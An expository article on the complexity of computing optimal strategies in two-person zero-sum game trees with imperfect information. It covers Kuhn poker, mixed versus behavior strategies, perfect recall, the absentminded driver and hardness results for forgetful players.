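# Computing optimal strategies in two-person zero-sum game trees with imperfect information

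## Game trees, hidden information and what counts as an optimal strategy

In a two-person zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are both such games, but a chess player always knows the whole position, while a poker player has to bet without knowing her opponent's cards. She does best if she sometimes bluffs, at moments her opponent cannot predict. How often she should bluff, and with which cards, is a mathematical question with a definite answer. The computational problem is to find that answer, given the complete game as a tree of all possible moves.

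John von Neumann proved in 1928 that optimal randomized strategies exist for finite two-person zero-sum games. Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed that the difficulty of computing them from a game tree depends on what the players remember. If a player can forget something she knew or did earlier in the game, even deciding whether she can guarantee herself a given payoff is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method. When neither player ever forgets, however, an algorithm can compute an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. This algorithm also limits how hard it can be to decide refereed games, in which two computationally unlimited provers argue before a fast referee. Proposals for having AI systems debate before a judge use a similar setting.

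### The tree and its information sets

A game tree, or extensive form, has a node for each situation that can arise, a branch for each move and a leaf with a payoff for each ending. In a zero-sum game, each leaf needs only one number, because player 2 receives the negative of what player 1 receives. At most nodes, one of the players chooses the next branch. At a chance node, the branch is drawn from a fixed probability distribution that both players know, as when a dealer shuffles and deals.

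Such a tree doesn't show what each player knows. Koller and Pfeffer illustrate the missing information in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* with a miniature poker game that Harold Kuhn described in 1950. The deck holds three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in a dollar and gets one card. Player 1 passes or bets another dollar, and player 2 then has the same choice. If player 1 passed and player 2 bet, player 1 gets one more chance to bet. After two bets or two passes in a row, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If a player passes after the other bets, the bettor wins a dollar. The tree starts with a chance node for the six possible deals, each of which leads to four decision nodes and five leaves, for a total of 30 leaves.

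Suppose player 1 holds the 2. Her opponent has either the 1 or the 3, and these are two different nodes of the tree. She cannot tell which node she is at, so she must act the same way at both. Together they form an information set, which is a set of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. The formal definition in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) requires all nodes of a set to have the same number of moves, because otherwise the player could tell them apart by counting her options. In Kuhn's poker each player has six information sets with two nodes each. A game has perfect information if every information set has a single node, as in chess.

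### Strategies and payoffs

A pure strategy fixes one move at every information set of a player. Koller and Pfeffer compare it to a "how-to-play manual". One entry might be to bet when holding a 3, after passing in the first round and seeing the opponent bet. A player of Kuhn's poker has six information sets with two moves at each, so she has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one before play begins and follows it to the end. In a behavior strategy, she instead randomizes separately at each information set. This works just as well for a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what she did or knew.

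Once both players have chosen their strategies, each leaf has a definite probability of being reached. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of the leaf payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. U(x, y) denotes this expected payoff when player 1 plays the mixed strategy x and player 2 plays the mixed strategy y.

A best response to x is a strategy y of player 2 that minimizes U(x, y). At least one best response is always pure, because the payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from its pure strategies, and an average cannot be better for player 2 than the best of them. Checking x against each of player 2's pure strategies is therefore enough to find its worst-case payoff.

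### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction solves games of perfect information in one pass through the tree, from the leaves up to the root. It gives each node the largest of the values below it if player 1 moves there, the smallest if player 2 moves, and the average if it is a chance node. This finds the value of the game and a best move at every node. Neither player needs to randomize, and a chess player with such a strategy could publish it in advance without losing anything.

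Matching pennies is about the smallest game on which the method fails. Player 1 places a coin under her hand, heads or tails up. Player 2 then places his. If the coins match, player 1 wins 1, and if they differ she loses 1. In the game tree, player 1 chooses heads or tails at the root. Each branch leads to a node where player 2 chooses heads or tails, and player 1's payoffs at the four leaves are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Player 2 has not seen player 1's coin, so his two nodes form one information set.

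Backward induction, applied node by node, has player 2 answer heads with tails and tails with heads, so every branch from the root is worth −1 to player 1. But player 2 cannot carry out this plan, because it requires different moves at two nodes he cannot distinguish. Since neither player sees the other's coin before choosing, the tree can also be drawn with player 2 at the root and player 1 choosing below him. Li and colleagues make the same remark about a cooperative version, in which two teammates win together if their coins match. In the competitive game, backward induction on the reversed tree gives player 1 +1 instead of −1, and both values are wrong.

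Backward induction also fails if we merge player 2's two nodes and look for a single best move there, because it has to solve the lower part of the tree before the upper part. Heads is a good move for him only if player 1 probably chose tails. That probability depends on her strategy higher up in the tree, which depends in turn on what she expects him to do.

The solution is to consider whole strategies at once. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if player 2 chooses heads, and 1 − 2p if he chooses tails. These payoffs are negatives of each other, so one of them is a loss unless both are zero, which requires p = 1/2. By the same calculation, player 2 must also choose heads exactly half the time, because at any other frequency player 1 has a reply that wins on average.

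### The minimax theorem and what it guarantees

Whatever player 2 does, a strategy x earns player 1 at least its worst case, the minimum of U(x, y) over all y. An optimal, or max-min, strategy is one whose worst case is as good as possible. Player 2 has the mirror-image task of choosing a y that keeps the most player 1 can get as low as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is the equation

max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y) = v,

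where x and y range over all mixed strategies. The number v is the value of the game, the expected payoff to player 1 when both players play optimally.

The left side of the equation cannot exceed the right, because player 1 cannot guarantee herself more than player 2 can hold her to. Proving that the two sides are equal is harder, and the equality depends on mixed strategies. With only pure strategies, the left side in matching pennies is −1 and the right side is +1, but with mixed strategies both are 0. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) quotes von Neumann's later remark that "there could be no theory of games" without the theorem. The theorem also implies that in zero-sum games, both players play optimally exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

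An optimal strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, including one who knows the strategy. Koller and Pfeffer stress this for game-playing programs, because an opponent might read the code or work out how a program plays by testing it. Only the outcome of the random draw has to stay secret. The guarantee covers only the average payoff. For example, a player who randomizes perfectly in matching pennies still loses half her rounds on average.

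An optimal strategy does not necessarily win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Suppose player 2 shows heads three times out of four. Player 1's optimal strategy still earns her an average of 0 per round, as it would against an expert. If she always showed heads instead, she would earn an average of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 per round, but if he noticed, he could make her lose one unit every round. Koller and Pfeffer accordingly describe the max-min strategy as the "optimal defensive strategy".

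Two optimal strategies can also differ in how much they gain when the opponent errs. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) gives an example in which player 1 picks a row of a table and player 2 picks a column. Two of its rows are enough to show the difference. In the top row, player 2 pays player 1 0 in the left column and 6 in the right. In the bottom row, he pays 3 in either column. The value of the game is 3. Any strategy in which player 2 chooses the right column with probability t up to 1/2 is optimal, because the top row then earns player 1 an average of 6t, which is at most 3. If player 1 picks the top row by mistake, she gets nothing when t = 0 but 3 on average when t = 1/2.

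### Linear programs

To solve a linear program is to make a linear expression as large or as small as possible while its variables satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Player 1's search for an optimal strategy has this form. Change matching pennies so that a match on heads pays her 2 instead of 1. Let p be her probability of heads and u a payoff she can be sure of. Against heads she expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and against tails 1 − 2p. Her program is

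maximize u, subject to u ≤ 3p − 1, u ≤ 1 − 2p and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

With p on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical axis, the permitted points lie on or below both a rising line and a falling line. The highest permitted point is where the lines cross, at p = 2/5 and u = 1/5. Player 1 plays heads less than half the time, even though heads offers the larger payoff, because player 2 has good reason to avoid heads too.

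Player 2 also has a linear program. If q is his probability of heads and w a limit on what he pays, he minimizes w subject to w ≥ 3q − 1 and w ≥ 1 − 2q, which gives q = 2/5 and w = 1/5. This program and player 1's are duals of each other. No u that player 1 can secure exceeds any w that player 2 can enforce, so if two solutions have u = w, both are optimal. By the duality theorem of linear programming, such a pair exists whenever both programs have feasible solutions. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) derives the minimax theorem from this result in a few lines. In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem takes more care. Dantzig's 1951 proof had a gap that Ilan Adler closed only in 2013.

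Dantzig's simplex method solves linear programs by moving along the edges of the permitted region from corner to corner. It is usually fast, but the first method with a polynomial time bound, which Leonid Khachiyan published in 1979, works differently. In November 2026 OpenAI produced a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on the length of the numbers. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes this as one of two big open problems in optimization that were solved in the same week. The other was whether a polynomial number of edges always suffices to get from one corner to another. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that it does not, so no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method fast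 from every starting corner.

### Measuring difficulty

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input, and they sort yes-or-no problems into classes.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains those in which every yes-answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
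- EXP contains the problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length.
- NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, with proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

Each class includes the ones before it. P is provably smaller than EXP, but nobody knows whether P equals NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow's example of an NP problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but there is no known way to find one that is much faster than trying every group.

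A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Li and colleagues give a reduction from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target k. Chance draws one of the n numbers uniformly at random. Player 1 sees it and says "in" or "out". Player 2 sees nothing and picks one of two tests. Let S be the sum of all the numbers that player 1's pure strategy marks "in". Player 1's expected payoff is S under one test and 2k − S under the other. The smaller of these reaches k only if S equals k, so player 1 has a pure strategy that guarantees k exactly when the subset exists.

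The difficulty disappears if she can randomize. If the numbers total at least k, she says "in" with probability k divided by the total, whichever number comes up, and her expected sum is exactly k. Mixed strategies are easier to compute here than pure ones, even though there are infinitely many mixed strategies.

NP-hardness is evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it doesn't prove that the problem takes exponential time. Researchers used to narrow this gap with a standard conjecture that 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2 to the power cn for every constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity,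 2026) that the speed-up does not extend to NP problems in general. EXP-hardness, by contrast, proves that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and EXP are known to differ.

### Rules, trees and matrices

All these measures refer to the length of the input, which depends on how the game is written down. The shortest description is usually the game's rules. Koller and Pfeffer wrote a language for describing games by their rules, Gala, in which blind tic-tac-toe takes about fifteen lines. In that game a player may mark a square with either an x or an o and shows her opponent only which square she marked. On the ordinary board there are 18 possible first moves, then 16, then 14, so the game tree already has 4,032 nodes at the third move. The normal form, a matrix with a row for every pure strategy of player 1 and a column for every pure strategy of player 2, is typically exponentially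 larger than the tree.

A linear program solves any zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its matrix, but this is impractical when the matrix is too big to write down. Even when a small circuit can compute each entry on demand, finding the exact value of the game from that circuit is EXP-hard. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* complements this known result with results on approximation.

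Li and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether player 1 has a pure strategy that guarantees a given payoff, when the input is either the game tree or the rules of the game. If both players have perfect recall and there are no chance nodes, the problem is in P for trees and PSPACE-complete for rules. With chance nodes, it is NP-complete for trees and NEXP-complete for rules. The games are the same in both cases, so the difference between trees and rules comes only from the length of the description.

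When players have perfect recall, Koller and Megiddo's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the rules take n symbols, and both the number of moves and the length of each move are polynomial in n, the tree has at most about 2 to the power nᵏ nodes for some constant k. A polynomial in that number is still only exponential in a polynomial in n, so writing out the tree and running the algorithm takes exponential time in the length of the rules.

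## Perfect recall and three kinds of strategy

A player has perfect recall if she never forgets what she did or knew. Formally, this means that for each of her information sets, she makes the same moves in the same order on every path from the root to a node in that set. If her moves differed between two of these paths, she could tell the two nodes apart by remembering her moves, so being unable to do so means she has forgotten something.

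Two of a player's moves count as the same only if she made them at the same information set. Suppose a poker player passes whatever her card is, and later cannot remember the card. She has passed once in every case, but passing with the 1 and passing with the 3 are different moves because they happen at different information sets, so she does not have perfect recall. For this reason, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a player's past as a list of pairs, each consisting of an information set and the move she chose there.

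Perfect information is a much stronger condition, because it also covers the moves of the opponent and of chance. Player 2 in matching pennies cannot see player 1's coin, but he has perfect recall because he has no earlier move to forget. In Kuhn's poker, a player decides whether to bet without seeing her opponent's card, but when she moves a second time she still knows her own card and that she passed. Every game with perfect information also has perfect recall, because each information set is a single node and only one path leads to it.

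### Randomizing before the game or during it

A behavior strategy gives each move c a probability β(c), and the probabilities at each information set add up to 1. The player makes a new random choice with these probabilities whenever she has to move, instead of drawing a complete plan before the game. Behavior strategies are much shorter to write down than mixed ones. In Kuhn's poker, a mixed strategy consists of 64 probabilities, while a behavior strategy needs only six.

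A player who never visits the same information set twice in one play can turn any behavior strategy into a mixed one by making all her random choices before play begins. The reverse conversion is harder, because a mixed strategy can correlate moves at different information sets, while a behavior strategy randomizes independently at each one. Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, then for each of her mixed strategies there is a behavior strategy that reaches every node of the tree with the same probability, whatever her opponent does. Two such strategies are called realization equivalent.

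To convert a mixed strategy into a behavior strategy, we divide probabilities. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 in Kuhn's poker and draws one of three plans. With probability 1/4 she bets at once, with probability 1/4 she passes and then answers a bet with a bet, and with probability 1/2 she passes both times. Her behavior strategy therefore bets with probability 1/4 in the first round. She moves again only if she passed in the first round, which rules out the plan to bet at once. The two remaining plans have a total probability of 3/4, and the plan to answer a bet with a bet has probability 1/4, so in the second round she bets with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

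In general, let μ[σ] be the total probability, under the mixed strategy μ, of the pure strategies that make every move in the sequence σ. This number is the realization weight of σ, and for the empty sequence it is 1. Because the player has perfect recall, a single sequence σₕ leads to each information set h. Write σₕc for that sequence followed by the move c. Von Stengel defines the behavior strategy by

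β(c) = μ[σₕc] / μ[σₕ].

If μ[σₕ] is zero, she never reaches h and can choose any probabilities there. Otherwise the fractions at h add up to 1, because every pure strategy picks exactly one move at h. The probability that she makes the moves c₁, c₂, …, cₖ on the way to some node is then

μ[c₁]/1 × μ[c₁c₂]/μ[c₁] × … × μ[c₁…cₖ]/μ[c₁…cₖ₋₁].

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves μ[c₁…cₖ], the probability that she makes the same moves under the mixed strategy. (If a denominator is zero, so is an earlier numerator, and both probabilities are zero.) Her opponent and chance contribute the same factors under both strategies, so the probability of reaching each node is also the same.

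A player with perfect recall therefore loses nothing by using only behavior strategies. If both players have perfect recall, any pair of optimal behavior strategies forms a Nash equilibrium. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen credit this result to Kuhn in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*.

The division can fail for a player without perfect recall. Different sequences can lead to different nodes of h, and the mixed strategy may require different probabilities at each node. She cannot tell the nodes apart, so she has to use the same probabilities at all of them. Carminati and colleagues note that Kuhn also showed that perfect recall is necessary for the equivalence.

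### A player who forgets her own bit

A small game shows how much the choice between mixed and behavior strategies can matter. Player 1 picks a bit, 0 or 1, then forgets it and picks a second bit. Player 2 sees neither bit and guesses 0 or 1. Player 1 gets 1 if her two bits agree and differ from Player 2's guess, and 0 otherwise. The two nodes where she picks the second bit, one after a 0 and one after a 1, are in the same information set, so she has imperfect recall.

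Player 1's pure strategies are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If her bits differ, she never wins, and if she always picks 00 or 11, player 2 can guess the bit. So she can guarantee only 0 with a pure strategy.

A behavior strategy consists of two numbers, the probability p that her first bit is 1 and the probability q that her second bit is 1. If player 2 guesses 0, she wins when both bits are 1, which has probability pq. If he guesses 1, she wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the product is at most 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4. She reaches this bound by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so her best guarantee with behavior strategies is 1/4.

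With a mixed strategy she can guarantee 1/2. She draws 00 or 11 with equal probability, so her bits always agree and player 2 guesses wrong half the time. She cannot guarantee more, because player 2 can guess by tossing a fair coin, and then she wins at most half the time, even if her bits match.

The game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Suppose it had one in which player 2 guesses 1 with probability r. Player 1 could win with probability r by always picking 00, or with probability 1 − r by always picking 11. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so her equilibrium payoff would be at least 1/2. But player 2 could respond to her p and q with the better of his two guesses, so her equilibrium payoff would also be at most 1/4, which is a contradiction.

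The minimax theorem does not apply here because it requires the average of any two of a player's strategies to be a strategy too. Always picking 00 and always picking 11 are both behavior strategies, but their half-and-half average is not. A behavior strategy picks each bit independently, so one that sometimes produces 00 and sometimes 11 must also sometimes produce 01 and 10. With behavior strategies, the left side of the minimax equation is 1/4 and the right side is 1/2, so a player does worse if she has to reveal her strategy first.

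Wichardt (2008) gave a counterexample of this kind in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) presents a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices agree, and the goalkeeper then tries to guess the side. Hansen and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game without perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavior strategies.

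A weaker kind of equilibrium does exist in the two-bit game. If both bits and the guess come from fair coins, player 1 gains nothing by changing her probabilities at just one information set, because her other bit is still random. To gain, she has to change both at once. The "multiselves" equilibria in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) build on the idea that a player acts as a separate self at each decision. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, with or without perfect recall.

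### Teams that agree on a plan

Player 1 in the two-bit game can also be a team of two people in separate rooms. One picks the first bit, the other picks the second, and they win or lose together. Neither forgets anything, since each moves only once. But the team, treated as a single player, has imperfect recall because the second teammate does not know which bit the first one picked.

Mixed strategies are the right model if the teammates can meet in private before the game. They toss a coin and agree that both will pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails, and they win half the time. Player 2 may know about the arrangement as long as he doesn't see how the coin lands. If he overhears everything they say beforehand, a shared coin doesn't help them, and behavior strategies are the right model. The teammates can still agree on probabilities, but each has to toss a coin alone, and they win only a quarter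 of the time.

Carminati and colleagues show that the translation also works in the other direction. They turn a forgetful player into a team by giving each of her information sets to a different person. This requires a game without absentmindedness, in which no information set can occur twice in one play.

The team should be treated as a single player who can change both teammates' choices at once, so not every Nash equilibrium among the three people is acceptable. For example, it is an equilibrium for both teammates to pick 0 and player 2 to guess 0. Neither teammate gains by changing alone, but they would win for certain if both switched to 1.

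Teammates can also use a shared coin to hide information from an opponent. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance picks a bit and shows it to one teammate, who publicly announces a bit. Her partner and their opponent then each guess the chance bit, and the team wins if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. An honest announcement helps both guessers equally. But if the teammates have secretly tossed a coin beforehand, the first can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Her partner can then always work out the chance bit, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time. The team therefore wins half its games, compared with a quarter without the shared coin.

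A single forgetful person differs from a team. To carry out the mixed strategy in the two-bit game, she has to remember which plan she drew until she picks the second bit. But if she remembers that she drew 11, she also knows her first bit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves mixed strategies out of its analysis because they would imply "a form of memory".

### The absentminded driver

Player 1 in the two-bit game knows whether she is picking her first or second bit. In some other games, a player can visit the same information set twice in one play and cannot tell the two visits apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this absentmindedness. It cannot occur with perfect recall, because the player has made at least one more move by the second visit and would remember it.

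In their example, a driver going home from a bar late at night has to take the second exit from the highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

The driver has two pure strategies. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of these, so it cannot exceed 1. If he instead tosses a weighted coin at each intersection and exits with probability x, his expected payoff is 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = (1 − x)(1 + 3x), which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at x = 1/3. Behavior strategies therefore do better than mixed strategies here, unlike in the two-bit game. A mixed strategy cannot reproduce the separate coin tosses, because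 each pure strategy prescribes the same action at both intersections.

The driver benefits from randomizing even though this game has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with a proof, published in 1957, that this can happen in one-player games only with absentmindedness. Without absentmindedness, some pure strategy is at least as good as every behavior strategy.

The example is best known for an apparent paradox. Suppose the driver cannot randomize and plans never to exit. When he comes to an intersection, he considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to have an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He therefore wants to change the plan, although he knew when he made it that he would come to an intersection.

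Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan he continues with probability 2/3, so he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first. So when he reaches an intersection, he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he could then use this belief to choose a new probability of continuing, for this intersection and any later one, he would choose 1/3 instead of 2/3.

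Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can choose only what he does at his current intersection and must take his behavior at the other one as given. On this assumption, he has no reason to depart from the best plan. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues and this is the first intersection, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5.

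Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that this assumption is possible but not compelling. The driver will face the same situation again in the same state of mind, so if he changes his mind now, he has reason to expect to do so again. They describe Lipman's alternative, in which the driver assumes that his choice now will also apply later. The only plan he would then never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 instead of 1.33. The dispute is about what a forgetful player controls, and it doesn't affect which strategies are optimal under perfect recall.

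### Who actually forgets

Imperfect recall is a strong assumption about a single person. Remembering one bit would raise player 1's guarantee in the two-bit game from 1/4 to 1/2. Marking the dashboard at the first intersection would get the driver home every time, so Piccione and Rubinstein have to assume he has no such aid. Real people also forget unpredictably, while an information set describes exactly what the player no longer knows.

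Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that the model fits some AI systems better, because designers know what their systems will retain. One example is a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but privacy rules forbid it from storing information about the driver. Another is an agent tested in a simulation before it acts in the real world, where it doesn't know what it did in the test.

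Copies of a program can be in the absentminded driver's position without losing any memory. Tewolde and colleagues describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones and is out of contact with its designers for a day. If every phone follows the same pure strategy, all users see the same content and the designers learn very little about what users like, so each phone should make its own random choice.

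Separate copies can also replace forgetting in experiments. Researchers who compare two poker programs can reduce the role of luck by erasing the programs' memories and replaying the same hands with the roles reversed (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015, *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*). Nobody can erase a human player's memory, so matches between people and programs have generally used two people and two copies of the program in separate rooms. The program in each room holds the cards that the human holds in the other.

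Teams are the most common application, according to Carminati and colleagues, whose examples include bridge partners, colluding poker players and groups of defenders in security games. The model suits teams well because it applies whenever teammates have different information and cannot talk during play, without requiring anyone to have a bad memory. A team can play a mixed strategy if its members can share a random draw that their opponents do not see. Otherwise, it is limited to behavior strategies. Similarly, copies of a program can carry out a mixed strategy together if their designers give them all the same secret random numbers, but they are limited to behavior strategies if each copy generates its own.

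## Why forgetful players make the problem hard

Koller and Megiddo showed that, given a game tree and a number t, it is hard to decide whether a forgetful player 1 can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least t. This is true for both mixed and behavior strategies. The problem is even harder if her opponent also has imperfect recall. They also found games in which her best behavior strategy uses irrational probabilities, so it can't be written exactly as a list of fractions.

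### A game that tests a formula

One way to prove NP-hardness is to turn a logical formula into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as

(a or b or c), (not a or b or d), (not b or not c or d).

The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, making a and d true and b false is enough.

In this one-player game, chance picks one of the m clauses uniformly at random. The player then assigns values to the clause's three variables, one at a time. She gets 1 if her values make the clause true and 0 otherwise.

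When she sets b, she knows only that the variable is b. She cannot tell which clause chance picked, and she has forgotten any values she set earlier. So all the nodes at which she sets b, under every clause, form one information set. Each clause adds seven decision nodes and eight leaves, so the whole tree has 15m + 1 nodes and a computer can construct it quickly.

A pure strategy fixes one value for each variable, so it is a truth assignment. Its expected payoff is the fraction of the m clauses that the assignment makes true. If the formula is satisfiable, the player can guarantee 1. If it isn't, every assignment makes at least one clause false, so no pure strategy has an expected payoff above 1 − 1/m. A mixed strategy can't do better, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of those of its pure strategies. A behavior strategy can't either, because the player never sets the same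 variable twice in one play, so every behavior strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy.

So she can guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm for games with forgetful players would therefore decide 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

The proof depends on her forgetting the earlier questions and her answers. If she remembered them, setting b after a would be a different situation from setting b after some other variable, and she could make b true in one and false in the other. Her strategy would then no longer be a single truth assignment, and we could not tell from its payoff whether the formula is satisfiable. One pass from the leaves to the root would find her best strategy. The same game works with a team of one member per variable. Three members answer in separate rooms, and they can be sure to win only if they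 have agreed on a satisfying assignment beforehand.

The proof also works if an opponent, rather than chance, picks the clause, as long as the player doesn't see his choice. Hansen and colleagues removed the opponent too, by having the player pick the clause herself in a way she cannot control. Suppose there are m = 2ᵏ clauses. She first moves left or right 2k times, always at the same information set, so she is absentminded. The moves are grouped into k pairs. If both moves in any pair are the same, the game ends and she gets 0. Otherwise, left-right counts as the bit 0 and right-left as the bit 1, and the k bits select a clause.

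If she goes left with probability p, both values of a bit have the same probability, p(1 − p), so she cannot favor an easy clause. This probability is at most 1/4, so she reaches each clause with probability at most (1/4)ᵏ = 1/m². Her expected payoff over all m clauses is therefore at most 1/m. She gets 1/m only if p = 1/2 and her values make every clause true.

### Approximate answers

Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can find the player's guarantee even approximately. In the 3-SAT game, an unsatisfiable formula might lower her guarantee by only 1/m, which an approximation could miss when there are many clauses. But some versions of 3-SAT have a large gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so even an approximate answer would distinguish them.

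A player who tosses a fair coin for every variable earns 7/8 on average, because only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables makes the clause false. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to do reliably better. For any δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment makes more than a fraction 7/8 + δ of the clauses true. If δ is small enough, an algorithm that computed the value of every 3-SAT game to within 0.06 would distinguish them, because it would report at least 0.94 for a satisfiable formula and less than 0.94 for the others.

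Carminati and colleagues prove that achieving a constant error is still NP-hard when the player always knows how many moves came before, so the problem's hardness does not depend on the player losing track of time.

### When both players forget

If only player 1 forgets, it is easy to check a strategy proposed for her. Once that strategy is fixed, her opponent faces a one-player game with perfect recall, and one pass through the tree finds his best response. If he forgets too, finding his best response can be as hard as finding a satisfying assignment of a Boolean formula.

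The 3-SAT game extends to this case. Each player sets a share of the variables, and player 2 wins if the clause is true. Player 1 has a pure strategy that wins with probability at least 1/m exactly when she can set her variables so that no setting of player 2's variables makes the whole formula true. Σ₂P is the class of problems about whether some choice works against every reply. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Carminati and colleagues credit Koller and Megiddo with proving that the pure-strategy problem is Σ₂P-complete.

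Carminati and colleagues settled the corresponding questions for randomized strategies, assuming that players know how many moves came before. For behavior strategies, the problem is also Σ₂P-complete if the algorithm may make a tiny error. For mixed strategies, it is Δ₂P-complete. Δ₂P lies between NP and Σ₂P, and contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. Their algorithm treats the search for a mixed strategy as a linear program with too many constraints to list, and uses answers to NP questions to find constraints that the current candidate violates.

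| Who has imperfect recall | Pure strategies | Mixed strategies | Behavior strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | NP-complete (in P without chance nodes) | in P | in P |
| Player 1 only | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Both players | Σ₂P-complete | Δ₂P-complete | Σ₂P-complete |

Hansen and colleagues show that deciding whether an equilibrium in behavior strategies exists is NP-hard, using a game in which both players forget. Player 1 names a clause twice, without knowing whether she has already named one. If the two clauses differ, she loses m³. Otherwise player 2 sets the clause's three variables, again with one information set per variable, and player 1 gets 1 if the clause is false.

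If the formula is satisfiable, player 2 plays a satisfying assignment, player 1 names any clause twice, and neither gains by changing. If it isn't satisfiable, the large penalty would force player 1 to put almost all her probability on one clause in any equilibrium. Player 2 would then make that clause true, leaving her with less than 1/m. But some clause is false under his most likely values, and by always naming that one she would win at least 1/8 of the time. With eight or more clauses, this is more than she was getting, so no equilibrium exists.

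### Irrational probabilities

Changing one payoff in the two-bit game, in which player 1 picks two bits without remembering the first, is enough to produce irrational numbers. She still receives 1 for two ones against a guess of 0, but now receives 2 for two zeros against a guess of 1. If her bits are 1 with probabilities p and q, her expected payoff is pq against a guess of 0 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of 1. She wants to maximize the smaller of these.

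She should use the same probability for both bits. For a fixed product pq, her payoff against a guess of 1 is 2(1 − (p + q) + pq), which is largest when the sum p + q is smallest. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. With p = q, her two payoffs are p² and 2(1 − p)². One rises with p and the other falls, so the smaller one is largest where they are equal:

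p = √2(1 − p), so p = √2/(1 + √2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

Her guarantee is p² = 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. If she could use a mixed strategy, she would draw 11 with probability 2/3 and 00 with probability 1/3, and expect 2/3 against either guess. When the payoffs and chance probabilities are fractions, there is always an optimal mixed strategy whose probabilities are fractions too, because it can be found by solving a linear program whose coefficients are all fractions.

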